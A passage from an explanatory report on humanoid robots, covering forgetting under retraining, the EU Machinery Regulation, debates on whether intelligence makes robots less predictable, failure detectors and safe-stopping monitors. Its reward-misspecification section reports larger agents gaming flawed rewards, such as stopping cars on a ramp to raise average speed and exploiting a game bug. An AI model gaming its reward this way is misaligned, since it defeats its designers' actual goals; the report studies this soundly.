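Backward transfer was −81.0 for one arm. Scores on the first four tasks averaged 18 at the end, so they must have averaged 99 just after the policy learned each task. A developer who tested only the newest skill at each stage would have seen near-perfect results.

Experience replay, which mixes old demonstrations into the training data, removed the problem. Keeping 2% of the recordings was enough for a backward transfer of +0.25, while keeping 0.2% gave −8.95. Backward transfer also depended on how often training used the recordings, falling to −21.1 when they supplied only one batch in twenty. With equal computation, replay beat training on all the tasks together, though joint training might have caught up with more.

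A less visible cause is the scaling of movements. A policy outputs numbers in a standard range, and software converts them into joint movements using statistics from the training data. If an output of 0.5 means 5 degrees under the old statistics and 20 degrees under the new ones, the arm will move differently even when the network's output hasn't changed. Zhu and colleagues found that the choice of scaling significantly affected the results. They also object that earlier studies computed these statistics over all the tasks in advance, which a developer can't do for tasks nobody has thought of yet.

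Those earlier studies, such as *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), were more optimistic. Zhu and colleagues reply that simulated tasks are too similar to one another and that the original pretraining may already have included them, so a skill that seems retained may never have depended on the later training. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Zhu and colleagues report that the earlier study also found a considerable benefit from keeping a very small amount of old data.

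Learning from the robot's own attempts may cause less forgetting than copying new demonstrations. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) fine-tuned VLAs on one simulated task after another with reinforcement learning and found little loss of earlier skills. When the researchers substituted supervised training on recorded actions, the forgetting returned. Supervised training raises the probability of a recorded action however unlikely the old policy was to choose it. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens actions the policy already tries, so the policy stays closer to what it was. One measure of the distance is the divergence

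$$D(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the old policy and $\pi$ the new one. If the old policy reached from the left 90% of the time and the new one does so 70% of the time, $D$ is about 0.12. If the new one reaches from the left only 10% of the time, $D$ is about 1.76. The paper cites earlier work in which forgetting rose with this distance.

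The method also needed a pretrained VLA and a form of fine-tuning that adjusts relatively few parameters. Forgetting returned when any one of the three was missing. A robot that learns from reward in somebody's home after release is also exposed again to every flaw in that reward.

These scores don't show whether a goal changed. An arm that scores 0 on its second task may be trying and failing, or it may be completing the fifth task instead. Only a record of which task it completed, as in LIBERO-CF, would distinguish the two. The experiments also used arms rather than humanoids. Further training of a humanoid's whole-body controller could worsen its balance or gait. Bora's simulated robot stopped practising its fastest walk when a new training stage reset the speed curriculum.

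### Which humanoids learn after sale

A humanoid could learn in use, with its network changing from one job to the next in the customer's building. Or the maker could collect data, retrain the network elsewhere and send out a new version, which leaves time for testing before release. Public descriptions mostly fit the second pattern, and they don't establish that any humanoid on sale retrains itself in a customer's home.

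Figure's Helix 2.5 has a separate version for each chore, so learning to fold towels can't damage bed-making. But the published counts can't be used to predict what would happen if one network had to learn all three chores in turn. When 1X opened orders for its home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, it said that an employee could guide the robot remotely through chores it didn't know, and that this would help it learn. It is unclear from that statement whether the network in the house changes or the company retrains it later.

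The owner of a Unitree G1 can fine-tune a policy for it with NVIDIA's workflow. The robot doesn't learn as it works, but its new behaviour comes from the owner's training rather than from the maker. An owner who fine-tunes on one new chore at a time, without mixing in old recordings, would be repeating the procedure that lowered the score of Zhu and colleagues' robot arms to 31.4. For any kind of update, the most useful disclosure would be the new version's scores on the old chores.

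### The EU's rule on self-evolving behaviour

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, covers machines whose behaviour changes through learning. It applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 governs machines that enter the EU market.

The regulation's strictest procedure is for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. An independent body, not the maker, has to assess them. When a machine has such a system built in, the procedure applies only to that system. A learned detector that stops a humanoid when a child comes close would plausibly qualify. A policy that folds towels probably would not, even if a bad update made it swing an arm at somebody, because folding towels isn't a safety function.

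Broader duties apply to the whole machine. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable, at the time of sale, from the way the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software that ensures a safety function must also allow data about its safety decisions to be recorded, and this data must be kept for a year.

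A defined task is much easier to state for a robot that loads one kind of machine than for one sold to help around the house. The regulation also leaves "self-evolving" undefined. A network that updates itself in the home clearly fits the term, but one that learned in a laboratory and stays frozen until the next release may not. If it doesn't, most of the humanoids described here would fall outside these provisions, although the regulation's general safety requirements would still apply. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine in a professional capacity can take on the manufacturer's duties, even if the modification is digital. Whether an owner's fine-tuning of a G1 counts as substantial depends on whether the maker planned for it and whether it creates a hazard that calls for new protective measures.

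## Does greater intelligence make a robot less predictable?

Retraining can make a robot harder to predict. Several writers have made the broader claim that intelligence itself makes a machine hard to predict, even if its network never changes. If they are right, each gain in a humanoid's abilities makes its behaviour harder for people to anticipate.

### Arguments from board games

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early case that greater intelligence makes a machine less predictable. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he described checkers programs that adjusted their strategy by studying records of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who wrote it. The programmer chose the factors it could weigh, such as pieces gained or lost, but not the weights it ended up with.

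Much of Wiener's worry was about speed. A machine may finish its task before anyone understands how it is doing it, and by then it is too late to intervene. This applies to any robot, however unintelligent. A person takes roughly a fifth of a second to react to something they see, and in that time Helix 02's System 0 sends about 200 rounds of commands. But speed alone doesn't make behaviour hard to foresee, since a scripted arm can move faster than anyone can react and still be predictable.

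Another argument is that people can't fully predict an agent more intelligent than they are. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge recalled that when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, an editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains the reasoning with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict them all, but can still be confident that Deep Blue will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, had made a similar point in 2008.

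Arbital also describes a hypothetical player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. You are therefore exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's. But a move you thought unlikely is probably good for a reason you missed if Deep Blue makes it, and probably a blunder if RandomBlue does. You can therefore find two players' moves equally hard to predict and still expect one to win and the other to lose.

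The argument fails in very simple games, where a person can also work out the best move. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that somebody could in theory do Deep Blue's calculations on paper to predict its moves. Robot developers do something similar when they run a policy in a simulator. They can predict its actions without having its skill, but only for the situations they simulate.

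A chess program also has a narrow range of possible actions. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. A humanoid robot could do that, so giving a program a body gives people more to anticipate, even if the program is no more intelligent.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues by contradiction that people cannot accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict those decisions, that person could make the same ones and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy notes that this rules out only precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, and that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance.

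The proof doesn't show that most of a more intelligent robot's behaviour would be surprising. People can predict many of its decisions because the decisions are easy or because they have watched the robot make them before. The proof also doesn't apply to current humanoids, which aren't smarter than every person and can still fail to make a bed in one out of three attempts.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given kind of behaviour. Engineers can still analyse a particular program. A policy network typically does a fixed amount of calculation for each decision, so an engineer can compute its output for any given input, but there are far too many possible inputs to check them all.

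Michael Nielsen objected that the laws of physics would rule out some outcomes however intelligent machines became. Physical limits are useful for predicting what a robot can't do. An arm that reaches 80 cm from a fixed base can't hit somebody standing three metres away unless it throws something.

### Uncertainty about motion and outcome

Entropy makes the difference between foreseeing actions and foreseeing results measurable. If the possibilities have probabilities $p_i$, the uncertainty in bits is

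$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Suppose two robot arms fetch cups from a table where people keep moving the cups. The scripted arm always follows the same path and succeeds 60% of the time. The adaptive arm chooses among eight grasps that seem equally likely to an observer, and it succeeds 99% of the time.

| Invented example | Uncertainty about motion | Uncertainty about outcome |
|---|---|---|
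| Scripted arm | 0 bits (one path) | 0.97 bits (60% success) |
| Adaptive arm | 3 bits (eight grasps) | 0.08 bits (99% success) |

Adaptation has made the outcome more predictable and the motion less so. An owner who wants the cups fetched will find the adaptive arm more predictable, but somebody standing beside it may not, because they need to anticipate its motion to avoid being hit. If two of the eight grasps swing the elbow through the place where they stand, they have a one in four chance of being in the way on each attempt. With the scripted arm, they could learn the path and stand clear of it.

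The two kinds of uncertainty don't add up to a constant, since the totals here are about 1 bit and 3 bits. Entropy also doesn't measure danger, because eight grasps that differ by a centimetre have the same 3 bits of entropy as eight that sweep across the whole room.

The figure also depends on what the observer knows. If the position of the cup's handle determines the grasp, then somebody who can see the handle and knows the rule has no uncertainty left:

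$$H(\text{grasp} \mid \text{handle position, rule}) = 0.$$

A designer might be able to work out such a rule, but a visitor couldn't be expected to know it.

### What recovery does for predictability

The main argument against linking intelligence to unpredictability is that a more capable controller can recover from disturbances that make a simpler one fail. Galanti and colleagues' planner, for example, retried after a failed grasp and had a success rate of 97.3%. The uncertainty about the result of a single trial was therefore about 0.18 bits, compared with 0.65 bits for the VLA alone.

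However, recovery usually makes the motion more varied. A robot that can retry may reach for the cup once or three times. A humanoid that can step after a push is more likely to stay upright, but a bystander has to guess where its foot will land.

A more capable robot can also be harder to predict. Uncertainty about the outcome is highest when a robot succeeds half the time, while a robot that nearly always fails is easy to predict. In Figure's trials of Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes, pretraining on human behaviour made the robot much more successful, but it also raised the uncertainty about the outcome of a single chore from 0.41 to 0.99 bits.

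By this measure, a household robot that starts out failing at nearly everything has to pass through its least predictable stage before it becomes reliable. Figure's trials suggest that Helix 2.5 was close to that stage. Policies for simulated arms are closer to being reliable, and π0.5 is now reported to score 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus.

### How an arm moves when it succeeds

A success rate doesn't show how the arm completed the task. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo et al., 2026) examines only the successful runs of three VLAs on a simulated arm, comparing runs on the standard LIBERO tasks with runs on the altered versions in LIBERO-Plus. In one run with a different camera angle, π0.5 dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate, and the benchmark counted the run as a success.

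The researchers measured how long each run took, how far the gripper opened and closed in total, and how jerky the movement was. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. They also measured how much successful runs differed from one another, using the median absolute deviation,

$$\text{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_i\,\big|x_i - \operatorname{median}_j(x_j)\big|,$$

where $x_i$ is the value for run $i$. The table shows what happened on the Spatial tasks when the camera moved. Each change is relative to the same policy with the ordinary camera, and is the median over ten tasks.

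| Policy | Success rate | Duration | Jerk | Spread of durations | Spread of jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 69.7% | +22.5% | +24.1% | +142% | +160% |
| VLANeXt | 68.0% | +4.2% | +3.2% | +58% | +22% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 43.4% | +15.6% | +35.3% | +317% | +122% |

π0.5 and VLANeXt succeeded almost equally often, but the motion of π0.5 changed much more. An engineer choosing between them by success rate would have had no warning of this. The percentages don't show how large the variation was in absolute terms, because a policy with very consistent runs to begin with can show a large relative increase.

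Across 63 combinations of policy, task group and change, larger drops in success tended to go with larger changes in motion, but the correlations were only moderate (0.40 to 0.56 for duration, jerk and gripper movement). Sometimes the more successful policy's motion changed more. On the Long tasks, for example, π0.5 succeeded more often than VLANeXt under four kinds of change, but its jerk also increased more under each.

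Less varied motion isn't necessarily a good sign either. When the lighting changed on the Goal tasks, the spread of gripper movement in successful runs fell by 28% for π0.5 and 21% for VLANeXt. Higham and colleagues suggest that the policies may have become worse at recovering from a bad grasp, so that only the clean runs still succeeded. They didn't test this explanation, and the policies may simply have produced fewer kinds of movement. The study used no physical robot and didn't measure intelligence, so it can't establish that smarter policies move less predictably, but it does show that developers need to measure motion directly to understand it.

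### Capable agents and flawed rewards

More capability can also make an agent better at exploiting a mistake in its reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this on software agents in four simulations: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents with networks of different sizes on them, and scored the agents on what the designer intended. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

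Larger agents did worse by the designer's standard with five of the nine rewards, and with four of those five the decline was abrupt. In one traffic task, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all eleven travel at 27 m/s, so the average speed is 27 m/s. If it stays on the ramp, the other ten travel at 30 m/s and the average is $(10 \times 30 + 0)/11 \approx 27.3$ m/s. Because the reward is based on average speed, it is slightly higher when the car stays on the ramp, even though its passenger never gets home.

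Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from visible trends won't always predict how larger agents will behave, because smaller agents may show no sign of the same behaviour. If the same holds for robots, a developer who trains a larger whole-body controller on the reward used for a smaller one can't rely on the smaller controller's test results.

Larger agents didn't always do worse, though. In a version of Riverraid that rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, agents with more parameters usually flew better and scored more points in the real game. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. With another Riverraid reward, using a larger network did no harm but training for longer eventually did, so the count of five depends on how capability is increased. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes documented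 reward exploits as typically unintended but benign.

None of these agents controlled a robot, and their behaviour was consistent. Once the larger networks had learned to stop their cars on the ramp, anyone who had watched a few runs could have predicted the next one. The designer was surprised because they had expected the agent to aim for short journeys.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

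A robot's errors can be the same every time or vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose two robots are supposed to put a cup on a mark. One always puts it 10 cm to the left, and the other puts it 10 cm to the left or right with equal probability. Both have a mean squared error of 100 cm². A person can learn to allow for the first robot's error, but can't tell in advance which way the second will miss.

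Statisticians separate the two kinds of error with the formula

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the consistent part of a robot's error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) define error-incoherence in *The Hot Mess of AI* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a robot that always misses to the left by the same amount and 1 for a robot whose misses vary with no consistent direction. They used this measure to ask whether more capable AI would tend to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by doing things that served no goal.

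They tested language models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, software problems and questions about AI safety. For most tests they collected at least 30 answers per question. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but less consistent.

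The results for model size are less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. In another experiment, small networks learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger ones got closer to that point, but a larger share of their remaining error was variance.

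This measure is easy to misread because it is the share of the error that comes from variance, and that share can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has 4 and 16. Error-incoherence doubles from 40% to 80%, but the larger model is more predictable in the ordinary sense because its variance is less than half as large.

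RobertM makes a similar objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, conceded in the comments that parts of an accompanying blog post were sloppy. He defended the paper itself, noting that greater intelligence went with more incoherent errors in two of the three settings in its main comparison.

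Those two settings are the imitation experiment and a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations, humans and AI models by intelligence and coherence. Neither tests an AI model on a realistic task, so RobertM's argument about size is stronger. But the results fit Sohl-Dickstein's more cautious claim that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent.

He considers the link with task length extremely robust. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but questions its cause. A long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one, in which case the effect comes from the questions, not the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

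If the finding carries over to robots, it matters most for the planner. A humanoid asked to prepare a whole house might fail in more varied ways than one asked to fetch a cup. Hägele and colleagues found that when they averaged $E$ answers from a model, the variance fell roughly in proportion to $1/E$. Averaging could help a planner choose its next step, but it can't help once the robot has acted, because further attempts at pouring a glass of water don't undo a spill on the first.

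### What an observer expects

Bystanders have to judge a robot from its movements. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish two properties of motion that can make this easier. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer would expect, given the robot's goal. It is legible if it lets an observer work out the goal quickly and confidently. Predictability requires the observer to know the goal already, and a visitor who walks into the kitchen usually doesn't know it.

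In their model, the observer expects the robot to act efficiently. The function $C[\xi]$ gives the cost the observer associates with a path $\xi$, for example its length. A path's predictability is

$$\exp(-C[\xi]),$$

so the cheapest path is the most predictable. For legibility, suppose the hand starts at $S$ and has reached $Q$. If the possible goals seemed equally likely at the start, and we count only the cheapest way of completing each path, the observer's belief in goal $G$ is

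$$P(G \mid S \to Q) \propto \exp\big(V(S,G) - V(Q,G)\big),$$

where $V$ is the cost of the cheapest path between two points. The belief grows as the hand makes progress towards $G$.

In a simple example, two cups stand 40 cm in front of the hand, one 10 cm to the left of centre and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot is reaching for the right-hand one, and the observer's cost is 0.2 per centimetre. If the hand moves straight towards the right cup, halfway there it is 20.6 cm from that cup and 25 cm from the left one, and the observer's belief that the right cup is the target is about 71%. If the hand instead swings out to 15 cm right of centre at the same distance forward, it is still 20.6 cm from the right cup but 32 cm from the left, and the belief rises to about 91%. The detour adds 4.4 cm to the path, which cuts the predictability score by more than half.

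A robot can make its goal clearer by moving less predictably. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) confirmed this conflict between clarity and predictability in experiments reported in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. However, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found in *Generating Legible Motion* that people with no special training understood moderately exaggerated movements better but became confused and less confident when the exaggeration went too far.

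A more capable policy isn't necessarily predictable or legible. Training for success rewards movements that work, whether or not an observer would expect them or could infer the robot's goal from them. For example, Helix 02 used its hip to shut a drawer.

A human shape could make a robot easier or harder to predict. Observers know how people reach, turn and step, so they may expect a humanoid to move the same way. Those expectations should help when the robot tracks recorded human movement. They could mislead when a joint turns further than a human one, or when the robot's gaze is a poor guide to its attention. People usually look at what they are about to pick up, but Helix 02's palm cameras can guide its hand towards a cup that its head isn't facing.

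This follows from the model and doesn't measure how often people are misled. Dragan and Srinivasa cite evidence that people expect efficient action from robots as well as from humans, and they tested their ideas with a simulated point, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB and a human. They say a key challenge is finding the cost function each observer has in mind. To test the effect of the human shape directly, researchers could show people the same arm movement on a humanoid and on a bare arm, stop it halfway, and ask which object the robot was reaching for. If people were more confident about the humanoid but no more accurate, its shape would be misleading them.

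## Detecting and limiting behaviour that was not predicted

A robot's maker can't foresee everything the robot will do, but can test it before release, monitor it while it works and give it a safe way to stop. A clean test record is weaker evidence about the robot's future behaviour than it seems.

### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a robot completes $n$ test runs without failing. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

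$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With HoST, a physical G1 stood up in all 20 attempts, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%. Even 300 runs without a failure would be compatible with a rate of about 1%. At that rate, a robot that does 200 tasks a day has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$ of failing at least once a day. Getting the daily probability below 5% would require a failure rate under about 1 in 3,900, and demonstrating that rate would take roughly 11,700 runs without a failure.

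These bounds also hold only if the test runs are a random sample of the jobs the robot will later do. Suppose 5% of a household's requests are of a kind the developer never tested, and the robot fails at 40% of them. Those requests alone produce an overall failure rate of 2%, twice the upper bound calculated from the 300 clean runs.

Repeating a test in the same place does little to solve this. If a policy has learned a shortcut that always fails in certain kitchens, 30 runs in each of ten kitchens count as only ten independent checks for it. Even if every run succeeded, the results would be consistent with the shortcut failing in up to 26% of kitchens. Bora's push test was misleading for a similar reason, because every push came at the same point in the stride. The count also restarts after an update, because the retrained network is a different policy from the one that passed the tests.

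### Turning disagreement into an alarm

Monitoring can help in situations that nobody tested. Many VLAs, including π0.5, output movements without a probability, so a developer can't use one to judge how well training prepared the policy for the current scene. The developer can instead run the policy several times with different random starting numbers and measure how much its actions vary. But the actions may vary only because more than one would work, such as reaching round either side of a bottle.

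Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, vary the network instead. If the demonstrations determined the right response to a scene, small changes to the network shouldn't alter the action much. If they left the response open, slightly different networks should disagree. In statistical terms, the total variance of the action $a$ in situation $x$ splits into two parts:

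$$\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, \theta)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}(a \mid x, \theta)\big].$$

The first part is the variation within a single network with parameters $\theta$. The second part, which the detector is meant to estimate, is the variation between networks that the training data could equally well have produced.

Training many large networks would be expensive, so Lee and Har make four altered copies of the existing one. In nearly every layer of π0.5's vision-language part, they change one matrix of trained numbers, $W_0$, to

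$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,A^{(k)}\big(B^{(k)}\big)^{\top}.$$

Here $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ are narrow matrices of random numbers, $\sigma$ sets the strength of the change, and $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the matrix. Using narrow matrices takes far fewer random numbers than changing every entry separately. Each copy stays fixed throughout a run, and only the original network controls the arm.

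All five networks receive the same image, instruction and starting noise. The detector computes the variance of each predicted action value across the five, then averages these variances over the chunk of actions to get a score. For example, if the networks would move the gripper by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 cm, the variance is 0.004. If they would move it by −2, 0, 1, 3 and 3 cm, the variance is 3.6. The detector averages the last five scores to smooth out brief jumps.

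To set the alarm threshold, Lee and Har recorded 50 successful runs in familiar conditions, noted the highest score in each, and used the second highest of these peaks. The peak of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 51 possible places in the ranking, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 2/51, or about 4%. This guarantee doesn't cover false alarms in unfamiliar conditions or how many failures the detector will catch.

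The researchers tested the detector on 6,000 simulated runs from LIBERO-PRO, which changed the position or appearance of objects, or the background. They also fine-tuned π0.5 to put a green cup in a box with a TM5-900, a physical robot arm, and tested it with a black cup in 50 runs, of which 30 succeeded and 20 failed.

The table compares the detector with four alternatives. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged.

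| What the detector measures | AUROC, simulation | Balanced accuracy, simulation | AUROC, real arm | Balanced accuracy, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between altered networks | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.862 | 0.825 |
| Variation with different starting noise | 0.814 | 0.712 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Spread of predicted hand positions | 0.843 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Unfamiliarity, using a trained novelty detector | 0.736 | 0.630 | 0.948 | 0.908 |
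| Unfamiliarity, using distance from known examples | 0.625 | 0.568 | 0.822 | 0.733 |

The trained novelty detector did best on the real arm but much worse in simulation. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity may be more closely correlated with failure in a single-task setup like theirs. Their own method was more consistent, but its AUROC was only 0.640 when objects moved in the Object tasks. They used 30 labelled runs, including 10 failures, to choose $\sigma$ for the real arm, although they call the method training-free. On those runs, setting $\sigma$ to 0.1 gave an AUROC of 0.750, while 0.3 gave 0.400, which is worse than guessing.

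When the detector caught a failure, its alarm came on average 56% of the way through the run in simulation and 51% on the real arm. Lee and Har show examples where the alarm came before the failure. They computed the alarms for the real arm afterwards from recorded inputs, so the results don't show whether stopping the arm at the alarm would have helped.

False alarms could be a serious problem in daily use. A balanced accuracy of 0.76 could mean that the detector catches 76% of failures and raises a false alarm in 24% of successful runs. For a robot that does 200 tasks a day and fails at two, that would mean about 48 false alarms a day, and the owner would probably switch the detector off. If the detector had the same balanced accuracy but a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would raise about ten false alarms a day and catch just over half of the failures.

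### Consistency and progress

Sentinel, a monitor that Agia describes, needs no altered networks. Its first part compares successive plans from the same policy. If a policy predicts 16 actions but carries out only 8 before predicting again, the last 8 of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. The monitor samples many plans each time, measures the distance $\hat D$ between the old distribution $\bar\pi$ and the new one $\tilde\pi$ over the shared moments, and adds up these distances during the run:

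$$\eta_t = \sum_i \hat D\big(\bar\pi_i,\ \tilde\pi_{i+1}\big).$$

Comparing distributions avoids an alarm when the policy happens to sample a left-hand route after a right-hand one. The threshold comes from successful runs, as in Lee and Har's method.

Agia tested the consistency check on two simulated mobile robots closing a box. When the boxes had sizes outside the training data, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs. The check detected 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 93% of the successful runs. Three detectors that compared camera images with familiar ones raised an alarm in every successful run, because an unusual box looks unfamiliar whether or not the robot can close it.

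A robot can also fail consistently, for instance by standing still or moving steadily in the wrong direction. In tests dominated by such failures, the consistency check caught only 44% of failures. Sentinel's second part, a vision-language model, uses a description of the task, a video of the run so far and the time limit to check whether the robot is making progress. The two parts together caught 93% of failures, with a 7% increase in false alarms.

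On a physical mobile robot that pushed a chair under a table, the consistency check caught 8 of 10 failures, the vision-language model caught 9, and the two together caught all 10. Together they also raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs, and their warnings came an average of 9.6 seconds into the run. By the same calculation as for clean test records, catching 10 of 10 failures is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%.

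The vision-language model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer. The experiments first appeared in 2024, so a newer model may be faster, but even one second is long for a humanoid that has started to fall. A model like this is better suited to detecting slower failures, such as the robot putting away the wrong dishes.

Agia's thesis includes two other methods, which are applied before or after a run. One traces a policy's successes and failures back to the demonstrations that influenced them most, which can reveal a shortcut the policy has learned and show the developer which recordings to remove. The other estimates in advance whether a sequence of skills will succeed. For example, a robot might place a cup well at the back of a shelf but then be unable to reach it for the next step.

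### Why cutting the power is dangerous

An alarm is useful only if the robot can respond safely. Most industrial machines are fail-passive, meaning that they become safe when they lose power. An emergency stop can therefore cut power to the motors at once, which safety engineers call Stop Category 0. A walking humanoid would fall if its motors lost power. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, put the average current humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg, and warn that a falling one could trap a small child or a pet.

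In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens describe a robot whose safe state is a balanced stand, which it can hold only while its sensors, motors and balance controller keep working. They call this the fail-passive gap. They tentatively compare stopping in a balanced stand with Stop Category 1, in which a machine comes to a controlled stop under power and the power is then cut. This robot, however, needs power to remain standing.

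Stopping too abruptly can also cause a fall. In the pendulum model, a robot moving forward at speed $v$ has to place its foot about $v\sqrt{h/g}$ ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest. At 1 m/s, with the centre of mass at a height of 0.9 m, that distance is about 30 cm. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step first.

Ding and colleagues built a 3 by 1.5 m work cell in which a Unitree G1 picked up and moved a small cube. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything crossing it, guarded the open side. When somebody interrupted a beam, a safety computer sent a wireless stop command, and the robot's balance controller brought it to a standing stop. The table shows how long each part of the response took.

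| Part of the response | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the interruption | 11 ms |
| Safety computer reads the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety computer decides | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms |
| Robot receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a stand | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. That figure corresponds to the measured wireless delay of 39 ms; with the permitted delay of 192 ms, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. The standard for placing light curtains assumes that a person walks at 1.6 m/s, so they could cover about 1.8 m in the shorter time and 2 m in the longer one. Both distances exceed the short side of the cell, and the robot may also be walking towards the person.

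If the connection fails, the robot is supposed to stop and stand still by itself. This addresses the kind of fault seen in the Beijing robot whose legs kept moving. Ding and colleagues interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, and the G1 reached a balanced stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. With no falls in twelve trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 22%. The researchers leave a full study of reliability and stopping distance to later work.

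A certified machine has to meet a far stricter standard. For a comparable emergency stop with contactors, Siemens calculates 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about 400 million failure-free hours, or some 47,000 years for one machine. Engineers instead calculate it from the components' failure rates, the redundancy between them and the share of faults the system detects. Nobody has such figures for the G1's balance controller, and the robot's onboard computer isn't safety-rated. Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim certification for the complete system.

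### Predicting whether a stop will work

A controlled stop may fail from some positions and succeed from others. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to tell them apart. For each state $x$ of the robot, it estimates

$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr(\text{the robot reaches a safe stand without a fall or collision} \mid x).$$

The researchers recorded a physical G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and released it. They then loaded the recorded states into a simulator, triggered the stop from each one and labelled the state safe or unsafe according to the result. Running these tests on a physical robot would have meant repeating the task up to each state, and might have broken something. Because most states are safe, the method takes more samples from the kinds of situation where the current network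 makes mistakes.

This made better use of the data. After training on about 7,300 labelled simulated states, the network recognised 87.9% of unsafe states. A network trained on a similar number of evenly spaced states recognised 78.3%, although it was slightly better at recognising safe states.

On five new recordings from the physical G1, the monitor recognised 94.1% of unsafe states but only 70.0% of safe ones, so it would often have interrupted the robot unnecessarily if it had been allowed to trigger stops. Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. In simulation, the monitor recognised 99.4% of unsafe states and 62.1% of safe ones at the most cautious setting, and 81.5% and 98.9% at the most permissive.

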